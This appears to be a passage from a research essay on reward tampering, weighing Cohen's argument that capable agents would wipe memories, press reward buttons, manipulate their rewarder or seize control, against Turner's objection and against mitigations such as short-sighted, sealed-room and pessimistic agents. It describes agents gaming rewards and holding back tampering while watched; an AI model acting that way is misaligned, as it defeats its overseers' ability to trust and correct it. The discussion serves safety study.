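An interviewer asked Cohen whether an agent could instead erase its memory of the times it got less than full reward. Cohen doubted that this would be the way to maximise reward under any model of the world consistent with the agent's experience. But when the agent's own predictor computes a novelty reward, it is the way to maximise reward under a correct model. An outside scorer therefore prevents the agent from raising its reward just by damaging itself.

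The argument doesn't apply to some agents. Cohen thinks that, for a chess program, the hypothesis that winning brings reward is much simpler than the hypothesis that it is on a planet where a computer is simulating a chess game. The program would also struggle to test the second hypothesis by moving pawns. The agent in the five-by-five grid is similarly confined, so a permanent record it can't reach should be enough to protect its scorer. A robot with arms and a network connection has many more ways to test such a hypothesis.

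In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner questions whether trained agents seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Training selects behaviour that earned reward in the past, Turner argues, and this needn't make the agent care about reward. One of Cohen's interviewers compares it to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, where no dog learns that there is a prize. A later note restricts the essay to methods that don't plan, such as the REINFORCE algorithm that Africa and Ting used.

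Cohen replies that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to learn during play what counts as success. It must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. He also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to. His reply seems right for agents that must keep learning new goals, but less so for a robot whose only job is to map buildings. An agent might also work out exactly where its reward comes from and still not want it, much as Hibbard understands methamphetamine but doesn't take it.

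This dispute matters less for wiping than for Cohen's larger conclusion, because training can reinforce pressing the button whether or not the agent wants reward. But if the agent can see that the designer has disconnected the button from the reward, an agent that wants reward should stop pressing at once, while one following a reinforced habit should keep pressing until further training changes it.

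Another kind of reply is to accept the argument and design agents that break one of its assumptions. A short-sighted agent, which counts only its next few rewards, gains little from a long experiment or an elaborate takeover, but it still gains plenty from wiping. In the grid, an agent that has finished a tour can lose 0.1 points by wiping and earn a point on the next move, so it needs to look only two steps ahead to benefit.

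Cohen also proposes sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and ending the episode when the door opens. The agent then cannot affect the outside world during the episode, which is the only period it cares about. That might protect everyone outside, but the agent could still manipulate the person and, if the scorer were in the room, tamper with it.

A third design makes the agent pessimistic. For each plan, the agent considers the models that fit its experience reasonably well and assumes that the one predicting the least reward is true. It tends to avoid plans unlike anything it has tried, because some plausible model predicts they will go badly. This might prevent a first attempt to tamper with the scorer, but it would also discourage much of the exploration that a novelty reward is meant to encourage.

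The interviewers suggested training the agent on examples in which paper covers the camera and the reward doesn't count. Cohen answered that somebody would have to tell the agent when the reward doesn't count, perhaps with a button. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thought the agent might eventually dismiss this explanation if it were made complicated enough, and wanted someone to find out whether it would. Extra checks on a novelty scorer might help in the same way, as well as making the scorer physically harder to reach.

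The argument also limits what we can learn from the gridworld. Cohen points out that an agent would gain little from tampering if people noticed and shut it down, so a capable agent might leave its reward alone until it could keep control of the reward. A weak agent that ignores the button probably hasn't learned what the button does, while a strong agent might ignore it because it expects someone to be watching. Africa and Ting note that language models are getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated.
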